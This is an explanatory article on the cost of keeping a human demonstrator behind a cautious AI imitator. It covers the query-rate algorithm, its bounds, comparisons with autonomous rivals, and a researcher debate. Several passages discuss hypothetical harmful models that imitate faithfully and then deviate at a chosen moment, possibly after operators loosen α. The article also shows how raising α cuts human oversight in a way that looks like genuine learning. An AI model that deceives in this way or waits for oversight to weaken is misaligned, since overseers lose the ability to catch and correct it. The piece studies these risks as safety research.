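# Economic pressure to ask less of, or remove, the human demonstrator behind a cautious AI imitator

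## What does the human demonstrator do, and what decides how often it is asked?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns to act from the behaviour of a person who already does the task well (the demonstrator). Researchers have used it for driving and robot control, and training a language model to predict human text word by word is also a form of it. It is attractive for AI safety because a system that does only what a trusted person would have done should be about as safe as that person.

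Most AI imitators learn first and act afterwards. The demonstrator works for a while, engineers train a model on the record, and the model then runs alone. But the imitator's own actions affect which situations it meets next, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. In online imitation learning, the demonstrator stays available after deployment. The imitator makes most decisions itself, passes some to the human and keeps learning from the answers. The operator has to pay for the human's time, while a competitor whose system never waits for a human does not. The operator therefore has a constant commercial reason to consult the human less often or to remove the human altogether.

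*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a fully worked-out design of this kind. At every step, the imitator either picks an action itself or queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action. The query rate is the share of steps that are queries. When queried, the demonstrator considers the situation and everything that led up to it, then does what they would have done if they had held the job all along. They do not approve or veto the imitator's proposals or grade its past work. The imitator learns only from the actions the demonstrator picks.

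### The algorithm, step by step

The imitator starts with a collection of models of the demonstrator. Given any history of events, each model assigns a probability to every action the person might take next. Each model also has a prior weight, which is the probability, before any data come in, that it is the right one. The weights sum to one. The collection may be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. Cohen and colleagues give the example of all computer programs that run in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Because a model's predictions can depend on the entire history, the imitator can in principle handle a demonstrator who learns, tires or changes habits, as long as some model in the collection describes the change.

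When the demonstrator answers a query, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had given to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The results are the posterior weights. The imitator does not update the weights after steps it takes by itself, because those steps carry no information about the human, and counting them would let the imitator treat its own output as confirmation of its guesses.

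The imitator then selects the top set, the models it still treats as plausible. It ranks all models by posterior weight and goes down the list, including a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The operator fixes α, a number between zero and one, in advance. The top set therefore never holds more than 1/α models, and if α is above one half, it holds only the highest-ranked model.

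For each possible action the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to it, and takes the action unaided with exactly that probability. Where the models disagree, these minimum probabilities sum to less than one. The shortfall is θ, the probability of a query at that step:

θ = 1 − (sum, over all actions, of the lowest probability that any top-set model gives to the action)

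Taking the minimum makes the imitator cautious. If any model in the top set gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own. And if the true model is in the top set, the imitator acting alone is never more likely to take an action than the human would be.

The imitator queries the human when its models disagree, not merely because the human's behaviour is random. If every model in the top set describes a person who flips a fair coin, the minimum probability of each outcome is one half, θ is zero, and the imitator flips the coin itself. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the work in 2021, presents this rule as a safeguard against a model that predicts the human faithfully for a long time and then stops doing so at a harmful moment. The proposed remedy is to "ask for help when plausible stochastic models disagree".

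Cohen and colleagues survey earlier imitators that also had rules for when to ask the human. Zhang and Cho (2017) built a simulated driver that called for help whenever its predicted error passed a threshold. Hoque and colleagues (2021) observed that people often find it more convenient to answer several queries in a row than to be interrupted at scattered times, so they changed the rule to keep asking until the predicted error fell well below that threshold. The human is then interrupted less often but answers more queries in total. All of these systems worked in settings that restart after a failure, whereas the 2022 design must work in an environment that never resets.

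### A worked example

Suppose three models remain, X, Y and Z, with posterior weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the human can take only action A or B. X gives A a probability of 0.9, Y gives it 0.8, and Z gives it 0.2.

Under the selection rule, a model counts if its weight, divided by the combined weight of itself and the models above it, is at least α. This ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, for X. For Y it is 0.3/0.9, about 0.33, and for Z it is 0.1/1.0, or 0.1.

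| α | Models in the top set | Lowest probability of A | Lowest probability of B | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | X, Y and Z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | X and Y | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

With α at 0.05, the imitator asks the human on seven steps in ten, and nearly all of those requests are due to Z, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Raising α to 0.2 excludes Z, and the query probability drops to one in ten. At 0.5 only X is left, so no other model can disagree with it and the imitator never asks the human. If Z is the true model, the imitator at that setting takes action A nine times in ten, while the human would take it twice in ten.

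"Loosening the threshold" for this imitator means raising α, the bar that models have to clear. A higher bar admits fewer models, and a smaller set of models disagrees less, so the imitator tolerates more uncertainty before it asks the human.

A single answer from the human can also remove most of the need for further queries, or none of it. With α still at 0.05, if the human answers a query by picking A, the weights become 0.675 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0.025 for Z. Model Z falls below the threshold, and θ is 0.1 instead of 0.7 the next time the same choice comes up. If the human picks B instead, the weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with Z in the lead, and θ stays at 0.7.

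With α at 0.5, neither of these things can happen. The imitator never queries the demonstrator, and the weights change only when it does, so X permanently remains the only member of the top set, whether or not X is right.

### Why queries thin out but need never stop

The first theorem in the paper, which its authors call Limited Querying, puts a ceiling on how much asking there can be over an unlimited lifetime. In symbols:

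E[ θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ] ≤ |A| · (1/α³) · (24/w + 12)

Here E is the expected value, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the query probabilities at successive steps, |A| is the number of available actions, and w is the prior weight of the true model. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite, even over infinitely many steps.

Queries must become rare because the expected sum of θ³ is finite. Every step at which θ is 0.1 or more adds at least 0.001 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps must be finite. The same holds for any other positive threshold. The paper first proves a bound on the total squared disagreement among the leading models for a learner that sees every outcome. The exponent is three for the imitator because it sees the human act only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ. Its learning slows as queries become rarer, so its guarantee is weaker than the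 one for a learner that sees everything.

The sum of the cubes of the query probabilities can be finite even if the expected number of queries grows without limit. Suppose that θ, the query probability, were one divided by the square root of t at step t. The cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million. The average query rate would have fallen from 0.2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, but the demonstrator would still be needed. Cohen and colleagues derive from the same theorem that the expected number of queries in the first t steps grows no faster than t to the power 2/3. If it grew at that maximum rate, a run eight times as long would have four times as many queries, at half the average rate.

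Queries also continue because two models that agree on everything that has happened so far can still disagree in a new situation. The theorem does not limit how many such situations arise or when, and θ can jump from near zero to a high value when one does. The demonstrator's work therefore consists increasingly of unfamiliar cases at unpredictable times.

The operator can lower the ceiling on the number of queries by a given step by raising α. The ceiling is proportional to 1/α, so a tenfold rise in α lowers it tenfold. The ceiling also depends on the prior weight w, which the paper suggests improving by starting with a block of consecutive steps in which the demonstrator does everything, with human involvement falling only afterwards. If many of the wrong models make different predictions early on, they lose weight quickly, and the true model enters the mixed phase with a much larger share.

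The ceiling is nearly useless for predicting the demonstrator's workload, though, because 1/α³ is enormous for any α small enough to be cautious. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence "unfortunate" and do not know whether a better proof would remove it. People disagree about how many queries a serious deployment would need.

### The travel-agency simulation

The paper's one experiment illustrates the numbers at toy scale. The demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends a kind of restaurant to each of three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and looks that suit Instagram. For each client and feature, the travel agent picks "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but does so by intuition and can't write the probabilities down. There are therefore twelve unknown probabilities with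 three possible values each, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, models.

The danger is that a client will quit, which happens once the recommendations so far are more than a hundred times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star will quit after one recommendation without one.

With α set at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries (plus or minus 53) per run of 32,768 steps, across 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. The human was therefore asked on about 1.5 per cent of all steps, which slightly understates how much the imitator relied on the human for decisions. In the simulation, only three steps in eight, on average, call for a recommendation, and on the rest all the models predict no action. The human made about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 decisions in each run.

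A snapshot from step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious the imitator is with α at 10⁻¹⁴. The models in the top set gave one combination of features for the second client probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The favourite, the model with the most support, gave it 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest figure, 0.11. A model giving that figure still counted, although it was by then about four million times less likely than the favourite. This caution also protects the clients. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator can never make a recommendation alone that lacks a feature the client always wants, because the true model gives such a recommendation a probability of zero.

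Nobody could have predicted 487 from Theorem 1. If all the models start with equal weight, its upper bound on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The simulation did far better than the guarantee, but it had three clients with fixed tastes, and the demonstrator's true habits were among the half-million candidates from the start. The published runs also use a single value of α, so they don't show how many queries a looser setting would have saved or how many clients it would have lost.

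### The assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models

All the theorems in the paper assume what learning theorists call realizability, meaning that the collection contains a model that matches the demonstrator exactly. If it contains no such model, w is zero and the ceiling in Theorem 1 is infinite. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as one of the main weaknesses of their results and concede that it is infeasible for many uses, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but leave the proof to others.

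Both the assumption and doubts about it are common in the field. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) lists earlier papers that rely on it and points out that it can fail even when a person demonstrates by remotely controlling a robot of the same make and model. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) notes that the policy behind human-written text probably belongs to no reasonable class of models, yet language models trained to imitate that text perform well. An imitator can therefore still perform well when the assumption fails, but the guarantee no longer holds.

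If no model in the collection matches the human, a low query rate can mean that the models agree with one another but not with the human. Suppose the travel agent in the simulation wanted a Michelin star for some client four times in ten, a figure that no model has. The answers to queries would gradually favour the models with 1/3 over those with 2/3. The 2/3 models would very probably drop out of the top set, and the imitator would then act on 1/3 without asking.

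Some theory supports keeping the demonstrator available. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) compares learners that can question the expert during training with learners that have only a fixed set of demonstrations. The usual argument for questioning the expert is that errors otherwise accumulate over a long series of decisions. The paper finds a separate advantage when none of the learner's models matches the expert, and this advantage appears even in tasks with a single decision.

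### Fewer queries as a design goal

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. It studies a learner that has a human mentor and can make irreversible mistakes. The learner asks for help when its situation is too far from those in which the mentor has already shown what to do, and it also makes a few random queries. It doesn't keep a posterior over models of the mentor. Under standard assumptions, which again include that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, the learner's average performance approaches the mentor's while the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps.

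The bound on queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, but how much more slowly depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It grows as the number of steps raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, it still permits a query on about half of the first million steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and add that the method needs perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

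Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily hard to learn, any learner either queries constantly or is almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe. Queries can safely become rare only if the human demonstrator is predictable enough for earlier answers to apply to new situations.

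Researchers on both lines want the human to do less over time. One of the two criteria in the 2025 paper on the mentor is that the learner should "become self-sufficient", which it defines as a query rate that goes to zero. For the Bayesian imitator, Theorem 1 limits how often the demonstrator is queried. This is useful where the demonstrator's time is scarce, and it also shows that the leading models have stopped disagreeing, which the later safety theorems depend on. An imitator that always asked would match the human perfectly but would be useless. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) states the aim even more directly in its title. It studies a system that labels users' questions and can either guess or consult an expert.

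In later work, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same imitator to restrain a reward-seeking AI agent. They write that the continuing potential need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback", but they find the theorem on the sum of cubes reassuring. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They report that the exact algorithm is intractable, that how to approximate it is an open question, and that no state-of-the-art language model was trained this way. For now, the pressure on an operator to ask less applies to a design that exists only in theorems and a toy program.

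The design predicts that the query rate will fall, and the guarantees need it to, so a fall is not in itself a sign that somebody is removing the human. But an operator can also cause the same fall by raising α, as the example of the three models shows. With α at 0.05, one answer of A from the demonstrator lowers θ from 0.7 to 0.1, because the answer is evidence against Z. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2, without asking the demonstrator anything, also lowers θ from 0.7 to 0.1. Someone who watched only the query rate could not tell the two cases apart. They would need to see α and the record of who chose which action.

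## What does a query cost, and how does that compare with a rival that never asks?

An operator cannot work out what the demonstrator costs from the query rate alone. Each query adds human time to a step that would otherwise take only machine time, so the burden depends as much on the machine's speed and price as on the human's.

### Time and money per step

The imitator has to run its models at every step, because only then can it tell whether they disagree. With probability θ it then waits for the demonstrator. If m is the machine time for one step and h is the time it takes to get an answer from the human, then:

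mean time per step = m + θ × h

The cost has the same form:

mean cost per step = machine cost per step + θ × cost of one human answer

An autonomous rival with the same hardware needs only m per step, so queries make the imitator's average step longer than the rival's by the fraction θ × h / m. In the table, a human answer always takes 120 seconds.

| Machine time per step | Query rate | Mean time per step | Slower than the rival by |
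|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1% | 3.2 s | 60% |
| 2 s | 0.1% | 2.12 s | 6% |
| 0.2 s | 0.1% | 0.32 s | 60% |
| 0.02 s | 0.1% | 0.14 s | 600% |

Cutting the query rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the delay from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. If engineers then make the machine ten times faster, the delay returns to 60 per cent, even though the human's speed and the query rate haven't changed. To keep the delay at 6 per cent, the query rate would also have to fall tenfold. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, human answers add an average of 0.12 seconds to each step, so the imitator cannot exceed about eight steps a second on any hardware. Human answers also become more expensive relative to machine steps as those steps get cheaper.

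The need for human work can grow even while queries become rarer. A machine 1,000 times faster would take 1,000 times as many steps in its first month. At the fastest growth that the theorem on the sum of cubes allows, it would make 100 times as many queries. It would average a tenth as many queries per step, but the operator would need 100 times as many hours of human work.

Assuming that the imitator and the rival use the same machine time also favors the imitator, which has to run every model in its top set. In the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, and thought the extra computation needed to run the others might be an obstacle to the whole approach. With ten models in its top set, the imitator could use ten times as much machine time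 as the rival before it asks the human anything.

### What humans and machines charge for the same work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, supplies real prices for these formulas. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, the expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, which would cost $361 at median wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, which works out at about four and a half minutes and 76 cents per task.

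Suppose an imitator could do this work at GPT-5's price and speed, and passed a share θ of the tasks to the expert, who did them from start to finish.

| Share of tasks passed to the expert | Cost per task | Multiple of the rival's cost | Time per task | Multiple of the rival's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the rival) | $0.76 | 1 | 4.5 min | 1 |
| 0.1% | $1.12 | 1.5 | 4.9 min | 1.1 |
| 1% | $4.37 | 5.7 | 8.5 min | 1.9 |
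| 10% | $36.86 | 48 | 45 min | 10 |

The expert's fees equal the cost of the machine once the imitator refers one task in 474, or about 0.2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the imitator costs nearly six times as much as the rival, but the expert working alone would cost 83 times as much as the imitator. The extra $3.61 is only 1 per cent of what the customer would have paid the expert. A customer replacing an expert would hardly notice that sum, but one choosing between two AI services would see a large difference in price.

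Patwardhan and colleagues also priced a more common arrangement, in which an expert reviews all of the model's work and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. A review took 109 minutes and cost $86. With one attempt by GPT-5 per task, the savings shrank from a factor of 474 to 1.18, and the work was only 1.12 times faster. With repeated attempts, the factors were 1.63 for cost and 1.39 for time. The model itself cost 76 cents, about 0.25 per cent of the total in the one-attempt version. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work beat the expert's on only one task in eight, the arrangement cost more than having the expert do everything.

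Even with better models, the cost of review limits savings. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports a win rate of 70.9 per cent against professionals for GPT-5.2, up from 39 per cent for GPT-5. Under the GDPval formula, with the cost of review unchanged, the reviewed model then costs about a third as much as the expert. A model that always won would still cost about a quarter as much, because each piece of work would need an $86 review. To save more, an operator has to stop reviewing everything. One way to do that while keeping a human is to ask only when models disagree, which costs far less than full review at a query rate of 1 per cent.

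These figures leave out some costs on both sides. Patwardhan and colleagues expect that median wages understate what such experienced people earn. They also left out the price of catastrophic mistakes, which the operator of a rival that never asks would bear. When other professionals graded the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human's, they put about 3 per cent in the worst category, for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. That is at most about 2 per cent of all tasks. If an imitator could catch all these failures by passing 5 per cent of tasks to a human, the queries would pay for themselves once the average catastrophe cost the operator more than about $1,000. Nobody has shown that disagreement between models identifies such cases that well.

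On hard research problems, AI can lose its price advantage over people. In July 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compared human and AI spending on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then let AI agents spend more than $10,000 on the problem. The budget above which humans achieved more for the same money ranged from zero to $3,000, depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since, but the result shows that a human answer can be worth its price even before counting any safety benefit.

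### An illustration with 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. People moved agents from other problems and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another, but the agents did not stop to ask a demonstrator what to do next.

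Suppose, as an illustration, that the 10,000 agents had been cautious imitators. Each takes one action every 30 seconds for the full 88 hours and queries a human on 0.1 per cent of its actions, and each query takes five minutes of human time. The agents would take about 106 million actions and make 105,600 queries. Answering them would take 8,800 hours, so 100 people would have to work without pause for the whole 88 hours, or 300 people in eight-hour shifts.

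At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the demonstrators' answers would cost $1.3 million. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that models produce and companies bill for) on Navier–Stokes. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens of the wider effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best available model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At a query rate of 0.1 per cent, the demonstrators would add about a fifth to the bill. At 1 per cent, they would cost twice as much as the machines. They would also cost twice as much if the rate stayed at 0.1 per cent and machine prices fell tenfold.

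Each agent would wait five minutes about every eight hours, which would add less than an hour to the 88 hours. Recruitment would be a harder problem than the delay, because the demonstrators would have to join an unfamiliar argument about fluid flow partway through and decide within five minutes how to continue it.

The operator cannot avoid this bill by counting a longer stretch of work as one step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the problem, about one for every 39 of the imagined actions. If each message counted as a step, a query rate of 0.1 per cent would produce only 2,700 queries. But small disagreements between models about each of 39 actions can add up to a much larger disagreement about the whole series, so the query rate per message could be nearly 4 per cent. There would then be about as many queries as before, and the human would take longer to answer each one.

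### What softens the bill

A single agent in this illustration needs a human for only about 1 per cent of its time, so no operator would give each agent a demonstrator of its own. Pooling saves a great deal of slack. Under the standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random, an operator with 100 agents and two demonstrators has twice the staff that the average workload requires, and a third of the queries still find both people busy. An operator with 10,000 agents and 110 demonstrators has only 10 per cent to spare, and fewer than a quarter of the queries have to wait. Large operators can therefore afford a human more easily than small ones. (Even a pool has to pay standby costs when queries are rare.)

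*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how best to divide the people in such a pool among robots. It proposes a measure called return on human effort, which is roughly the success achieved per robot divided by the time each human spends helping. The paper's best method sends people first to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to those whose models are uncertain, and then to those at risk of failing. At the very start, it leaves failed robots idle so that the humans can concentrate on teaching.

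Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors over 10,000 time steps. The robots were two-legged walkers, four-legged walkers or hands turning a cube, and all robots of a kind learned from the same pool of answers. The method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of competing methods. The return also rose over time, so the robots improved faster than the hours of supervision added up. But the simulated supervisors were trained programs, and the researchers assumed that a supervisor could switch between robots instantly and always understood the situation at once. In a physical test, four robot arms pushed blocks with help from two people, and the method's advantage was small. One reason was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot could be uncertain about the next push without needing help. The Bayesian imitator handles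 this better, because it does not query if its models agree that the human picks at random.

Fleet-DAgger also saves human time by letting an uncertain robot that has not yet failed carry on by itself when no supervisor is free. In that situation, the cautious imitator has to wait to keep its safety guarantee. If it carried on, it would be acting on exactly the steps where its models disagree, and the safety theorems would no longer cover it.

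Waiting costs less if the hardware can be used for other work in the meantime. An operator can run many agents on the same machines and give a waiting agent's compute time to another, so a query delays one job without leaving the machines idle. The demonstrator can also answer queries in batches, as under the 2021 rule by Hoque and colleagues. Batching leads to extra queries, but these are worthwhile if most of the five minutes is spent understanding the situation rather than choosing the action.

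Pooling works less well if the agents all ask at once. Christiano suggested that all the cautious systems could stop at the same moment because of an event that is new to all their models. With 10,000 agents, 100 demonstrators and five minutes per answer, the last agent in the queue would wait more than eight hours. Shared learning would help if the agents faced the same question, since the first few answers could settle it for all of them, but not if the event raised a different question for each agent.

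### How many queries would a serious deployment need?

The calculations so far take θ as given. The fullest discussion of how low θ could go is also in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where Michael Cohen, the 2022 paper's first author, debated it with Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher.

Christiano opened with a deliberately difficult case. There are N models of the human, one of them correct, and N decisions that could end in catastrophe. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct model differs. At every other decision, a single wrong model differs and all the rest are right. The imitator must query at all N decisions, because each time the one model that differs might be the correct one. If all the models have equal prior weight, the correct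 model's weight w is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a realistic model of a person was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would put the number of queries beyond any budget.

Cohen accepted the reasoning and added that the bound in the paper is even worse, but considered the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. Most wrong models would fail early, many at once. If half the weight is on models that predict the wrong action, one answer from the human removes that half, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. This fast phase may end when the remaining models all predict the human well, and some of these may be harmful models that have been accurate so far. From then on, the number of queries grows with the ratio of the harmful models' total weight to the correct model's weight.

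The main disagreement is about the size of this ratio. In a prior that favours short programs, each extra bit of length halves a model's weight. A model of a person might be a trillion bits long, and Christiano would not be surprised if the correct model were 100 bits longer than an effective harmful one. The ratio would then be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If everyone alive answered one query every five minutes, day and night, 10³⁰ queries would take more than a quadrillion years.

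Cohen's best guess was that the correct model is shorter than a harmful one. A harmful model has to predict what the human would do and also determine when to deviate, so it seems to contain the correct model. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, as when a short program generates a long one and then runs it. Cohen also argued that if one harmful model has n times the weight of the correct model, a single query is enough to expose it. Christiano answered that a harmful model 100 bits shorter than the correct one would not be alone. Cohen conceded that it could be padded with useless bits in about 2 to the power of 100 ways, and that every version would still be simpler than the correct model.

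Kosoy sketched an algorithm for which the dependence on the ratio is exact in a simple case, where the human is deterministic and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The correct model has a prior weight of at least δ, and the harmful models have a combined weight of at most ε. At each step, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, the harmful models cannot account for the whole difference, and the imitator takes the action with the higher total. It also acts if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it queries the human and eliminates every model that predicted the wrong action.

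While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This phase takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, and there is room for only about ε/δ of those. The total is therefore:

number of queries = O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ)

The O means the bound leaves out constant factors. If ε is 1 per cent and δ is 0.01 per cent, the two terms are about 7 and 100. If ε is 2¹⁰⁰ times δ, the second term is about 10³⁰. Christiano agreed that this bound settles the question for a deterministic human, but expected a bound of about ε²/δ² for a human who acts partly at random. Under that bound, even an ε only 100 times δ allows about 10,000 queries. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend to such a human, because a series of probabilities can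 shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

Cohen also preferred to measure queries as a share of timesteps rather than as a total, writing, "I think about the long-run percentage of query-timesteps that we would tolerate." If harmful models keep postponing their deviation, the queries that would expose them also come later, so the share can stay low while the total keeps growing. The share is the right measure for a comparison with a rival, since θ is also a share. But it helps only if the queries are spread thinly, because no feasible run would be long enough to make 10³⁰ closely spaced queries a small share.

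In the same exchange, Cohen considered what a harmful model could still do if α were low enough for any deviation to trigger a query. It could wait in case "the operators quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". Cohen did not expect this to work, because the model would learn from the continuing queries that α had stayed low. This answer assumes that the operator keeps paying for the queries.

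Neither side has evidence to establish the ratio, which depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write. The travel-agency simulation does not help, since none of its models could turn harmful at a chosen moment. If the ratio is moderate, ordinary means could reduce the cautious imitator's cost, but if it is 2^100, no operator could run the imitator on any budget.

### Competing with a system that never waits

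Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which predates the imitator, separates two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. In most proposals, training costs end when the product is ready, but the online imitator never stops training, so its queries reduce both kinds of competitiveness. The heavy questioning at the start delays the product, and later queries make it slower and more expensive.

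Lower quality could be a bigger handicap than delay. In another comment on the 2021 post, Adam Shimi pointed out that an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator. If any other approach reached superhuman ability, imitation would be uncompetitive and there would be a "massive incentive to ditch it". Cohen agreed completely with the premise but described a different purpose for the work. Intelligent action consists of prediction and planning, he argued, and the imitator offers a safe way to predict. Engineers could combine such a predictor with a planner that aims higher than the human does, but the combination would need its own safety proof.

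The ceiling also limits the quality of each decision but not how many decisions are made or how fast. Ten thousand copies of a good professional, each working 90 times faster than the original, would be worth a great deal even if none ever had an idea the professional couldn't have had. But this value comes from speed and low cost, and the faster and cheaper the copies are, the more expensive a human answer is by comparison.

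Another reply is to make the demonstrator more capable. In imitative amplification, one of the proposals Hubinger analyses, a human answers questions with the help of the current model. Engineers then train the model to imitate the human and model together, and repeat the cycle. Hubinger expects this to be competitive for tasks that are mostly thinking, such as general decision-making, and less so for fine motor control. Its final performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier parts. If some problems need an insight that no such division can reproduce, the method will fail on them. Kosoy thought the cautious imitator could serve in such a scheme if α were set lower to cover the longer chain of imitation, and that the drawback would be limited. But a lower α means more queries, and each one now takes the time of a human who consults the model before answering.

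How much an operator gives up by keeping a human demonstrator depends on how good the autonomous rivals are, and by late 2026 they were strong. The Navier–Stokes solution answered a question that had been open for about 90 years, so no human demonstrator could have shown an imitator how to solve it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that the abilities needed for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had earlier found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and in November it found some abilities still growing exponentially. In office work, an operator who keeps a human has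 more than one rival, because several companies now sell systems of about the same standard. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has models do the GDPval tasks as agents with web access and ranks them against one another instead of against a human. In November, the top three models, from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, were within ten points of each other, well inside the margin of error.

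The rivals do less well where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times what Google found.

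Even the AI systems that OpenAI's researchers use sometimes need human help on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in mid-August, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Yet people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. On such work, the imitator competes with a system that also uses human time, so the difference in cost may be small. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

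The same report contains some evidence for Shimi's prediction. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the workloads it studied, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, and increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI reads this as researchers moving some of their work to models without the restrictions. The evidence is limited, because the restrictions concerned security rather than queries and the data cover one week at one company. But the shift is what one would expect if people who find a safeguard inconvenient turn to the nearest system without it.

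### Where the work can wait

For much of the work that AI systems do, a delay of minutes or hours does little harm. A travel agent's recommendation only has to arrive before dinner, and an e-mail to a client can usually wait until the afternoon. A delay can make a mathematical proof less valuable, though the proof is still true. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the great open problems, and finished within a week. If the imitator's queries had made that effort take 60 per cent longer, it would have lasted 141 hours instead of 88.

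In physical work, a system can pause safely only if it can reach a state where nothing bad happens while it waits. A warehouse robot can usually stop with its arm in the air. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than three kilometres in the 120 seconds listed for a human answer in the first table, so it would need a safe manoeuvre it can carry out before the answer arrives. A system defending a computer network against an automated attack may have no safe pause, because the attack continues while it waits.

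The safety theorems do not cover harm caused by waiting for the human to answer. Cohen and colleagues divide time into steps, and the world changes only after somebody has chosen an action, so in the mathematics nothing happens while a human thinks. Kosoy's sketch explicitly assumes that asking the human can never make safe behaviour unsafe, though Kosoy adds that this "can and should be questioned". If things can go wrong during the wait, an operator can have a safety reason as well as a commercial one for wanting fewer queries.

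## Why would an operator loosen the threshold as queries become rarer?

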